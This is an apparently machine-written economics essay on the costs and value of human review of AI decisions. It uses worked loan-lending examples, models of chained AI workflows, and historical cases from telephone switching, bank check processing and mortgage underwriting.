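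The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also stops 1% of sound decisions by mistake, and each mistake costs $50 in lost profit, false alarms add about 50 cents per decision to the cost of the check.

Now add an AI checker that costs 5 cents and catches 25% of errors.

| Error rate | Loss per error | Gain from the human check, after its $2 cost | Gain from the AI check, after its $0.05 cost |
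|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | −$0.50 | $1.20 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $13.00 | $12.45 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | −$0.50 | $1.20 |

The person costs $1.95 more per check than the AI checker and catches five more of every hundred errors. The extra cost is worth paying only if the error rate times the loss per error exceeds $39. If 1% of decisions contain errors, the organization saves money by using the AI checker, even though it misses more of them, unless an error costs more than $3,900. If 0.1% contain errors, that threshold rises to $39,000.

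The organization could also use both checkers, in which case the value of keeping the person depends on which errors each one catches. If their detections are statistically independent, the person still finds 30% of the errors the AI misses. With errors in 1% of decisions, the person's review is then worth $2 per decision once an error costs about $890. If the person instead finds everything the AI finds and only a little more, an error must cost $4,000 before the review is worth that much. Two employers whose checkers have identical detection rates could therefore be right to make opposite decisions. An employer deciding whether to keep a reviewer should measure what the person catches after the AI has finished.

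### Fixed costs and volume

Replacing a reviewer also has a cost that doesn't depend on the number of decisions. Someone has to install the AI checker, test it, rewrite procedures and decide who handles the cases it flags. The basic task model leaves out this cost, though Restrepo notes that economists have extended the model to include it.

Suppose the change costs $200,000, errors occur in 1% of decisions, and each error costs $500. The organization then gains $1.70 per decision by replacing the $2 human check with the AI check, because the AI check gains $1.20 and the human check was losing 50 cents.

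| | 10,000 decisions a year | 1,000,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from dropping the check | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly gain from replacing the person with AI | $17,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Time to recover the $200,000 | almost 12 years | about 6 weeks |

The smaller organization will probably remove its reviewer and leave its decisions unchecked, while the larger one will replace its reviewer with an automated check.

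Higher volume increases both the gain from a good replacement and the loss from a bad one, so a large organization has more at stake. If an error costs $5,000, replacing the person with AI loses 55 cents per decision, or $5,500 a year at the lower volume and $550,000 a year at the higher one.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate how much volume matters for tasks that rely on sight, such as inspecting baggage or reading X-rays. In their model, an employer can leave a task to people, automate it fully, or buy a less accurate AI system and have people do the rest. The third option is often the cheapest because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy.

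They estimate how much human time an imperfect system saves using entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about the right answer, because evidence shows that people take longer to choose when more uncertainty remains. An AI system that narrows an X-ray to a few plausible findings removes part of the uncertainty, and in the model, this saves a matching share of the radiologist's time. To estimate the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers with varying amounts of data, model sizes and numbers of categories, for 4,000 observations in all. With small-scale training, a system that sorted images into two categories could replace about 80% of the labor, and one with 500 categories about 35%. More training raised these figures to 91% and 75%.

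They then applied the model to 420 tasks in the US economy. A survey of 3,778 people familiar with the occupations supplied the accuracy each task requires, based on how often workers typically make mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many visual judgments each task involves, and researchers checked its estimates. The results depend heavily on who shares the system:

| Who shares one AI system | Pay for visual work worth automating | Through partial automation | Through full automation |
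|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one firm | 10.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% | 3.8% | 95.8% |

When each firm has to build its own system, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most are too small to recover the fixed cost. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for systems built by single firms, but partial automation almost disappears when one system serves everyone. They regard economy-wide sharing as an upper limit, but companies that sell AI services spread their development costs over many customers, which moves employers toward the economy-wide case in the second row.

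In this model, the people who remain under partial automation finish what the AI leaves uncertain, so they are closer to exception handlers than to reviewers. Nobody checks the answers that the AI does give. The model also counts only labor savings. It accounts for errors only through the required accuracy, so a task where mistakes are deadly is equivalent to one where they are trivial if workers make them equally often.

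Firms' payment records show the early stage of a shift from people to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, an expense management company, to follow firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, marketplace spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14% of these firms' total spending, while spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

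Stevens then compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers. Among the firms that had relied on them most, each dollar cut from spending on freelance marketplaces was associated with only 3 cents of additional AI spending. In the next group the figure was 30 cents, though that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens expects the true figure to lie between the two.

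Freelancers accounted for less than 1% of spending and still lost almost four-fifths of that share, so being a small cost did not protect them. But the firms that relied on them most turned to AI earliest. Stevens attributes this to the fixed cost of trying out AI, which a firm recovers sooner if it has more freelance work to replace.

The 3-cent figure probably understates the cost of AI. The data do not show what firms spent on AI from Google and Microsoft, or on engineers and infrastructure to use AI. Some firms may also have stopped buying the work without replacing it with AI, which would look the same in the payment data. The firms that relied most on freelancers had unusually high marketplace spending in late 2021, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Freelancers are also easier to remove than most reviewers, since a client can just stop hiring them.

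### Who pays for the error

So far, the losses that a check prevents have fallen on the organization that decides whether to keep it. Suppose instead that an error costs $5,000, of which the organization bears $500 and other people bear $4,500. If 1% of decisions contain errors and a reviewer catches 30% of them, the check prevents an average loss of $15 per decision, but the organization would have borne only $1.50 of that. By dropping the $2 check, the organization gains 50 cents per decision, while others lose $13.50.

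*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, builds a theory of the whole economy around this problem. It compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it halves whenever computing power doubles. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for errors to show, divided by the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for a mistake that stops a program from running and years for a bad investment.

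Nothing makes the cost to verify fall at the same pace. It can even rise, because experienced people check faster but may demand pay that grows faster still, and because automation removes the junior work in which people gain experience. The theory sorts tasks into four zones by comparing the cost to automate with a person's wage, and the cost to verify with a "verification budget", the most that anyone will pay for checking:

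| | Checking fits the budget | Checking exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and those in the right-hand column enter the runaway risk zone. Firms there use AI without checking it because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. Catalini, Hui and Wu measure this external loss as the amount of AI labor in use, times the share of it that nobody reliably verifies, times how far the AI departs from what people intended. If 40% of the work goes unverified and the departure is 5%, the loss equals 2% of all AI labor, so it doubles when firms use twice as much AI.

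An organization's budget for a check depends on how much the check is worth to it. In the example above, the check is worth $1.50 to the organization and $15 to everyone together. Because the check costs $2, it exceeds the organization's budget, and the task falls in the runaway risk zone. If the organization had to pay for the whole loss, the same task would be in the safe zone, with no change in the technology or the reviewer's pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise treats liability and insurance as ways to raise the budget.

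The theory is less convincing as a measure of how much harm to expect. It takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing as given instead of estimating them from data. It also assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing to output, although a lending system that is right 99% of the time is useful to the lender even when nobody checks it. Firms in the model use AI wherever it costs less than a person, so their willingness to deploy it unchecked is closer to an assumption than a result.

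Economic Forces concludes, more hopefully, that supervised production wins when errors are very costly. Its argument relies on "O-ring" logic, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If one faulty part ruins the whole product, a buyer should care about the cost per working unit, not the price of the part.

Suppose people do a piece of work for $20 and AI does it for $1 but makes additional errors in 1% of cases. If each additional error costs the organization $500, the expected loss is $5, and the organization gains $14 by using AI with no check, as Catalini, Hui and Wu would predict. If each costs it $5,000, the expected loss is $50, and unchecked AI leaves it $31 worse off. Even free AI would leave it $30 worse off. Economic Forces is right that a low price alone can't make up for costly errors, if the organization pays for them.

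Adding a reviewer doesn't always make AI worth using, though. A $2 reviewer who catches 30% of the errors reduces the $31 loss only to $18, so the organization should leave the work to people. If the reviewer catches 90%, supervised AI gains the organization $12 and is the best choice. An AI system whose additional error rate fell to 0.1% would be worth using even unchecked, so the argument fails if AI becomes accurate enough, though it holds however cheap AI becomes.

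The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe cases where different people pay for errors. Economic Forces takes its examples from fields where it expects the law alone to make errors very costly for the organization. The other account applies better where harmed people can't identify the error or can't recover their losses.

People who work with liability seem to take possible losses more seriously. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, asked four AI models and 31 experts to rate the danger of failure in work activities from 1 to 5. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most, the models' ratings averaged 2.51, compared with 2.69 for technology experts and 2.86 for experts in law, ethics and management. Where the models agreed, the experts' ratings were slightly lower than the models'. The paper also forecasts that high-risk work will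 resist automation, but this isn't independent evidence, because its scoring rule sets automation to zero for any activity rated 5.

Who bears the loss from an error can differ even between two decisions checked by the same reviewer. Suppose a wrongly approved loan costs the lender $5,000, while a wrongly refused one costs it $200 in lost profit and leaves the applicant to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. If 1% of each kind of decision is wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, checking an approval saves the lender an average of $15, and checking a refusal saves it 60 cents. At $2 a check, the lender keeps a reviewer for approvals but not for refusals.

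## Why checks in the middle of a workflow go before the final check

So far, each loan decision has had a single check, which the lender could keep or drop. But the lender's AI system might work in steps, reading the applicant's documents, estimating income and then drafting a decision, and an employee could check its work after any step. Whether one of these checks is worth its cost then depends on the checks before and after it.

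Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that must complete a fixed sequence of steps. The firm can complete each step in one of three ways:

- *Manual*: a person does the step without AI.
- *Augmented*: AI does the step and a person checks the output.
- *Automated*: AI does the step and its output goes straight into another AI step, with no check in between.

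An unbroken run of AI steps that ends in a human check is a *chain*. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks an AI for a report. The AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and writes a draft, and the data scientist checks only the draft. If the draft is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human cost of a chain is therefore

cost of checking the last step ÷ probability that every step succeeds

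Adding a step to the chain lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds, but each attempt still needs only one check, which costs the same however many steps it covers.

### Three steps, three checks or one

Suppose each of the lender's three AI steps costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, and a check costs $2 and finds every failure.

If the employee checks every step, an attempt at one step costs $2.10, of which $0.10 is the AI's work and $2 is the check. The AI needs 1/0.95 attempts on average, so each step costs $2.21 and all three cost $6.63. If the employee checks only the end, an attempt at the whole chain costs $2.30 and succeeds with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%. The average cost is then only $2.68, even though the AI has to redo all three steps after any failure, because redoing the AI's work costs much less than checking every step.

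| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check after steps 2 and 3 | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12.60 | $13.00 | $18.40 |
| 60% | $10.50 | $9.61 | $10.65 |
| 70% | $9.00 | $7.49 | $6.71 |
| 95% | $6.63 | $4.65 | $2.68 |

Three checks cost slightly less than one at 60% but slightly more at 61% ($10.33 against $10.13). A lender choosing only between three checks and one would drop two at once after a gain of one percentage point. If it also considered using two checks, it would drop one at about 52% and another at about 65%.

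Human tasks can disappear together even when the employer considers every arrangement. Suppose the AI is 95% reliable at reading documents and drafting decisions but poor at estimating income, which an employee can do by hand for $5. As long as the AI gets fewer than 27% of income estimates right, the cheapest plan is for the employee to check the document reading, estimate the income and check the draft. Above 27%, the cheapest plan is for the AI to do all three steps and the employee to check only the draft. The check on the document reading disappears along with the manual estimate because only that estimate separated the two AI steps.

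The employee's hours fall much less abruptly. Just above the threshold, the AI needs about four attempts per loan and the employee checks them all, so human work costs about $8.20 per loan, down from $9.20 just below it. If the AI's income estimates improve to 50%, human work costs $4.43 per loan. An employer could therefore remove most of its checkpoints well before it needs many fewer reviewers.

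Demirer and colleagues have an example in which AI takes over a step that it does badly. Costs are in units of a worker's time:

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm judges each step separately, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4. The lowest total is 15.6, when AI does all three steps and a person checks only step 3. The AI usually fails at step 2, but having a person do that step would break the chain and bring back 25 units of work at step 1.

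This gives some support to the prediction that expensive roles go first, since the manual work that costs 25 disappears and the check that costs 4 remains. But AI can take over step 1 only because a cheap check later in the workflow covers it, and you could not tell this from step 1's cost share. If a person had to check step 1 separately, using AI there would cost more than doing the step by hand.

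### What a final check misses

The model assumes that a check at the end finds every error. Suppose instead that each check catches 80% of errors, and that catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another. If the final check is equally good at finding errors from all three steps, 3.1% of the lender's finished decisions contain an error whether the employee checks every step or only the end.

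But early errors are often harder to see at the end. If the final check catches only 40% of the errors from the first two steps, 7.0% of finished decisions contain an error. Checking only at the end still saves about $4.07 per loan over checking every step, but it lets through about four more errors per hundred loans. The saving is worthwhile only if an error costs the lender less than about $104.

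Some kinds of error are especially likely to escape a final check:

- **Consistent errors.** If the AI misreads a payslip, the draft decision follows logically from the wrong income and looks sound.
- **Omissions.** A reviewer who reads a summary can't see the bank statement that the AI never opened.
- **Cases that never arrive.** If an early step screens out an applicant, nobody at the end sees the file.
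- **Actions already taken.** Rerunning the chain can't recall a refusal letter or reverse a payment.

A reviewer can catch more of the consistent errors and omissions by going back to the original documents, but this raises the cost of the final check. Demirer and colleagues note that chains still save money if the extra checking for each added step costs less than doing that step separately. In the lender's case, with 95% success per step and perfect detection, the cost of the final check could rise from $2 to about $5.39 before checking only at the end became as expensive as checking every step.

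The final reviewer may also know less than the people who checked the earlier steps. In the long-run version of the model, firms redesign jobs, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. This lets the firm pay less, but a reviewer who has never estimated an income is less likely to notice a wrong one. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell 2026) studies a related effect, in which doing one task makes a worker better at others. Workers then keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because the practice helps them with tasks that can't be automated. The same reasoning could justify leaving an intermediate check with the person who does the final one.

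### Evidence from real workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model: steps that use AI should come in runs, a step should be more likely to use AI if the steps next to it do, and AI should do less of the work where the steps it could do are scattered.

Their main data come from O\*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had judged which tasks AI could speed up substantially, and Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude indicated which tasks people used AI for. O\*NET doesn't give the tasks' order, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

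They also used 525 groups of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members record the steps in the order they perform them. These 13,482 steps had no AI labels, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the researchers counted the rest as not using AI.

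AI steps cluster weakly, but more than they would if the tasks were randomly reshuffled. In O\*NET, the average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, so more than half of the runs contained just one task. In the process data, the average run was 1.16 steps long, against 1.09 after reshuffling.

The researchers compared 10,708 O\*NET tasks, grouping similar ones from different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. This difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when they compared tasks only within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. That is still sizable, because people used AI for only about 13% of all O\*NET tasks. In these narrower comparisons, whether AI was used for a task two positions away made almost no difference.

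The scattering test compared workflows with the same share of steps that AI could do. In the process data, workflows with scattering one standard deviation higher had a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The effect size depended heavily on how closely a step had to match an O\*NET task, with estimates of −0.63 at one cutoff and −0.11 at another. In O\*NET, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

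In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues reported a significant effect of scattering in O\*NET as well. That version used a broader definition of what AI could do to measure scattering than to control for exposure, so its scattering measure may have partly captured how many tasks AI could do rather than how they were arranged. The newer version uses one definition for both.

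The order of the O\*NET tasks is another weakness. To check it, the researchers had GPT-5-mini reorder processes whose true order they knew. It ordered 70% of neighboring pairs of steps correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases. In loan application records from a Dutch financial institution, it mistook the label "accepted", which marked an early stage, for the end of the process. Errors like these probably add noise to the results more than they create them, since the runs also appear in the process data, where people recorded the order.

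Neither dataset records where people checked the work, which is the larger gap for human oversight. Someone may use Claude for three tasks in a row and read every answer carefully. In the February version, the researchers also looked separately at tasks that Anthropic's data classed as automated rather than augmented, and the effects of neighboring steps were smaller and often insignificant. The tests show that AI use tends to cluster, as it would if firms were building chains, but not that checks between the steps have disappeared or that neighboring AI steps caused the clustering.

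### When better AI makes the human task more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason why a person's remaining work might become more valuable. Its model formalizes the O-ring logic by treating a product's quality as the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the gain from automating the next, and a firm may adopt several machines together even if each has improved only gradually.

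*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor arguing in 2015 that when machines make some steps of a job more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps humans still do become more valuable. Autor based this argument on Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993.

Whether this helps a human reviewer depends on what the reviewer contributes. Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if every step succeeds, and an employee negotiates its terms after three AI steps. If each AI step is right 95% of the time, raising the negotiation's chance of success from 80% to 90% is worth 0.95³ × 0.10 × $1,000, or about $86 per loan. If each AI step is right 99% of the time, the same improvement is worth about $97.

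Now suppose the employee only looks for the AI's mistakes, catches them in 80% of the loans that contain any, and saves $1,000 each time. This checking is worth about $114 per loan when the AI steps are 95% reliable, but only about $24 when they are 99% reliable. The same improvement makes the negotiator 13% more valuable, but it makes the checker 79% less valuable because there are fewer mistakes to find.

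The O-ring effect therefore protects people whose work adds something to the result, such as deciding what to offer a borrower with an unusual income. It protects people who just look for errors only if the remaining errors are much more costly. Many final reviewers do both kinds of work, so the value of their work could rise for one reviewer and fall for another with the same job title.

Final review remains a bottleneck as long as the product can't go out without it and no machine can do it nearly as well. Software can take over the review when it can test the result directly, for example by comparing the income in a loan decision with the borrower's bank deposits. It is much harder to replace a person who judges whether a borrower's explanation for missing deposits is believable, because there may be no correct answer to test against until the borrower repays or defaults.

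The human's gains can also reverse. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating part of a task raises demand for human work on the rest, but automating the whole task lowers demand for human work. According to EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

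Full-time reviewers may be particularly exposed to displacement. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that because adopting AI is costly, firms are more likely to invest in it if it can replace a whole job, which is easier when the job has few tasks. An employee who only approves AI decisions has one task. An underwriter who also negotiates with brokers and handles complaints would still be needed for that work after the approvals were gone.

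### The order in which checkpoints go

These arguments suggest an order for the lender and for other employers whose AI systems work in several steps:

| Order | Human role | Why it goes at this point | Evidence in the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approvals between AI steps | A later check covers much of the same work, so the employer doesn't need a replacement | Indirect: AI use clusters in neighboring steps |
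| 2 | Routine final checks | Errors become rare, or software catches nearly as many | None |
| 3 | Exceptions, and sign-off that carries liability | AI is least reliable on unusual cases, and a signature also settles who answers for the loss | None |

The model explains why intermediate checks are vulnerable, but it cannot show that they go before final ones because it requires every chain to end in a human check. The better reason to expect this order is that an employer who drops a final check must either find a substitute or accept the errors it would have caught. As the earlier comparison of costs showed, accepting those errors is cheaper when they are rare or mostly harm other people, so routine final checks may not last long either.

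Exceptions and liability are in the same row, but they keep people employed for different reasons. People handle unusual cases because AI handles them badly and there may be too few to justify the cost of a new system. This protection weakens as AI improves. A requirement that someone sign and take legal responsibility could survive even if that person never finds an error, in which case it would protect the job without providing much review.

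Testing the order directly would require dated records of every checkpoint in a workflow, from before the employer adopted AI until well afterwards. The records would also need to show when each step took effect, because a checkpoint's position in the workflow can be misleading. If the lender's system pays out the money at step four of six, a check just before the payment is the last chance to prevent a loss, so it should last as long as a final check would. A check at step six can only be used to find out what went wrong after the money has been paid.

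## Telephone operators, bank clerks and loan underwriters

Dated records of individual checkpoints are rare, but telephone companies, banks and mortgage lenders left fairly good records of when machines took over certain work and what happened to the workers who had done it. Each case is closer to the oversight of AI than the one before. Telephone operators mostly did the work themselves, bank clerks recorded payments and also checked them, and mortgage underwriters decided whether a loan could go ahead.

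### The operators at AT&T

AT&T was the dominant US telephone company for most of the twentieth century, and at first its operators connected every call by hand. A light on the switchboard showed the operator that a caller was waiting. She asked whom the caller wanted, then plugged in the connecting wire or passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other party. She also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Nobody could make a call without her, so she was in the loop as Baum and Laux use the term, although she did far more connecting than checking.

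If expensive roles go first, hers should have gone early. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that 65% of telephone workers in the 1920 census were operators. This is a share of staff, and they give no share of cost. The cost share was probably lower, because wires and equipment were expensive, but they describe operators as the main variable cost of the business. Even so, replacing them took most of a century:

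- **1889:** Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invents a mechanical switch, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirected his calls.
- **Early 1900s:** AT&T tests automatic equipment and finds no material savings and no better service.
- **1917:** AT&T advises its regional companies to adopt the equipment in large cities. Its engineers expect to need 70–80% fewer operators.
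- **1919:** AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia.
- **1930 and 1940:** Dial service reaches 32% and then 60% of AT&T's system.
- **1978:** The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closes.

Switching machines did not match operators' connection times and error rates until the late 1910s. The operators' work was also tied to almost everything else AT&T did. To replace operators, the company needed other ways to time calls, write bills and help callers in an emergency. It also needed telephones with dials, new directories and customers who knew how to use both. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers.

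Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such links can make it unprofitable to automate even a very expensive task by itself. As an invented example, suppose one unit of service costs $1 before any savings. Automating switching saves 10 cents, automating billing saves another 10, and doing both tasks the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 15. With both tasks manual, the unit costs 85 cents. If the company automates only switching, it saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent saving, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates both, the cost falls to 65 cents, but it has to pay to convert both tasks.

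These links help explain the 30 years before AT&T's first conversion. The next 59 years had more to do with the size of cities. As the earlier example of fixed costs and volume showed, a machine pays for itself sooner where it handles more work. For telephones, the advantage of size was even greater, because manual switching became harder as the network grew. With 45,000 subscribers, there are about a billion possible connections. Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of switching as proportional to that number, so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much. This probably exaggerates the difference, since most pairs of subscribers never call each other, but adoption did follow city size closely:

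| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with some mechanical switching by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

Some small independent companies were exceptions and adopted Strowger's system early for rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

In its records, AT&T also attributed automation to rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators. But Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labor market, were no more likely to automate. The evidence that labor costs drove automation is therefore weaker here than in the studies of robots and minimum wages.

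One objection is that AT&T, as a regulated monopoly, had little reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators limited its return on capital, which encouraged it to invest in equipment, and that some local companies raised their rates to pay for dial service. They add that conversion took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have sped up conversion.

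When a smaller city converted, it usually did so all at once, and many operators' jobs disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, but their estimate of 0.443 on a log scale is equivalent to about 36%. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and were older on average. The number of managers and service inspectors rose slightly, from a low base, so employment held up better in supervising and checking the service than in providing it.

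This would not have shown up in national headcounts. Census figures imply that there were about 140,000 operators in 1920. By 1930 there were nearly 190,000, even though AT&T had converted almost a third of its system from manual switching. Americans made 45% more calls in 1927 than in 1917, and the exchanges that were still manual needed more operators to connect them.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, found that after a city converted, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators there fell by 50–80%. Later groups of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew, though those aged 16 to 18 tended to earn less. But ten years on, the operators who had lost their jobs were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have left the workforce or moved to lower-paid occupations.

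### Check processing at one bank

Bank clerks did more actual checking than telephone operators. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) studies two departments of one of the 20 largest US banks, which it calls Cabot Bank. In the downstairs department, "proof machine operators" typed in the amount of every check, added up each deposit and compared the total with the customer's deposit slip. If the two differed, they looked for the mistake.

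In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed each check and software that read the amount. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the checks, and people typed in the rest. A computer now compared the totals with the deposit slips, but a clerk called an image balancer still had to find the cause of any mismatch.

The bank needed 67 people per million checks in 1988 and 53 in 1998, and 22 of those 53 were image balancers. The department still grew from 67 people to 148, because the bank had bought other banks and its nightly volume had risen from one million checks to 2.8 million. The balancers earned $11.00 an hour, compared with $10.03 for the earlier proof machine operators (both in 1998 dollars).

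The software sometimes rejected an amount it had read correctly, which took a few seconds of typing to fix, and sometimes misread an amount, which was much more expensive to correct once an employee or customer noticed. The bank adjusted the software to minimize its own total processing cost. This is the private calculation described earlier, which may leave out mistakes that cost only the customer money.

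About 3% of checks went upstairs as exceptions, such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment, and large checks whose signatures needed verifying. Clerks there had narrow jobs, such as comparing signatures on checks over $2,000 or stopping payments, and a check could pass through three or four levels before reaching someone who could make the final decision. Because no clerk saw the whole account, a customer who wrote several checks and then tried to stop them might be mistakenly charged both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee.

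The bank reorganized this work so that one clerk handled every kind of exception for a given set of accounts:

| Stage | Clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 650 |
| After the reorganization, still on paper | 530 |
| After check imaging | 470 |

Two-thirds of the reduction therefore came from rearranging people's work before the new machines arrived. But managers had planned the reorganization with imaging in mind, and Autor and colleagues think it may not have seemed worthwhile otherwise. About 30% of the clerks left each year, so the bank cut 180 positions without layoffs.

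The remaining clerks had more training and more discretion, and average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. The number of clerks fell by 28%, but on these pay figures the hourly wage bill fell by only about 8%. The wage bill probably fell somewhat more than that, because the $10.64 average leaves out the fifth of the staff in higher-level jobs. Exceptions also continued to take most of the labor, with 470 clerks handling them upstairs and 148 processing all the deposits.

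Regulation protected some jobs at Cabot Bank, but not the checking work. The bank had to return paper checks to the banks that issued them, and customers could demand their own back, so it still employed people to package them. Autor and colleagues expected those jobs to disappear if the rules changed.

### Mortgage underwriting in the 1990s

Mortgage underwriting is the closest of these precedents to a person signing off on an AI system's decisions. Before 1990, underwriters checked applications against limits on a few quantities, such as the loan as a share of the house's value and the monthly payment as a share of the borrower's income. Applications that met every limit were easy to decide. For the others, the underwriter had to judge whether a strength, such as a large down payment, made up for a weakness, such as a low income.

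Lenders first tried to program computers to copy underwriters' judgments. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, describe this as a dead end. Underwriters found it hard to explain their reasoning, and it was unclear whether that reasoning was any good. Few borrowers default, so an individual underwriter rarely saw enough defaults to learn what caused them.

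The successful approach estimated the risk of default from records of past loans. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, turned its estimates into a one-page worksheet on which a loan passed if it scored 15 risk units or fewer. A borrower whose debt payments took more than half of their income got 30 units, but an excellent credit score took off 16, so the loan could pass with 14. A borrower with modest debts and a mediocre credit score could fail with 17. Under the usual manual guidelines, which limited debt payments to 36% of income, the first borrower would have looked worse than the second.

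Freddie Mac then had an unusual chance to compare the two methods, because it doubted the quality of about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender. Its staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half the loans as acceptable, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, borrowers whose loans had failed the worksheet were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind on their payments as those whose loans had passed. The loans the underwriters had rejected performed about the same as those they had approved.

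Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, later ran the same loans through two versions of Loan Prospector, the software that Freddie Mac released to lenders in 1995. Their results make it possible to calculate what share of the seriously delinquent loans (90 days late) each method would have flagged:

| Method | Share of all loans flagged | Share of delinquent loans flagged |
|---|---|---|
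| Human underwriters | 48% | 47% |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 55% | 91% |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 13% | 39% |

The underwriters did no better than picking loans at random. The 2000 version missed more bad loans than they did, but it flagged only about a quarter as many loans, so it left people far less work and turned away fewer good borrowers.

This result warrants caution because Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac and the loans came from a single program for lower-income borrowers. More importantly, the lender's own underwriters had already approved every loan in the sample. The comparison therefore shows that a second human review added almost nothing to the first, but not how many bad applications the first review had kept out.

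With Loan Prospector, underwriters went from approving every loan to handling exceptions. If the software rated a loan "accept", Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis, but a person had to underwrite any loan rated "caution" by hand. For accepted loans, people still had to collect the documents and enter the figures correctly. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) warned that the software's recommendation was worthless if people ignored red flags or entered false information.

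People also continued to assess borrowers whom the software couldn't, such as those with little or no credit history. Lenders still underwrote most of the riskier subprime loans by hand in 2006, according to Credit Slips. Even where people still reviewed every file, Freddie Mac encouraged lenders in 1995 to review lower-risk files less closely. It suggested a basic review for borrowers with credit scores above 660 and an especially detailed one for those below 620.

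The number of exceptions then fell. Gates and colleagues applied successive versions of Loan Prospector to the same set of applications from 2002. The 1995 version failed to accept 48% of applications from low- and moderate-income households, while the 2002 version failed to accept 17%.

Automated underwriting spread quickly. Loan Prospector processed 40,000 loans in all of 1995 and 40,000 applications a day by 2003. Fannie Mae, the other large government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, had a rival system. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders used one of these two companies' systems for about two-thirds of US mortgages in 2023. Almost all lenders automate at least part of their underwriting, according to *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024).

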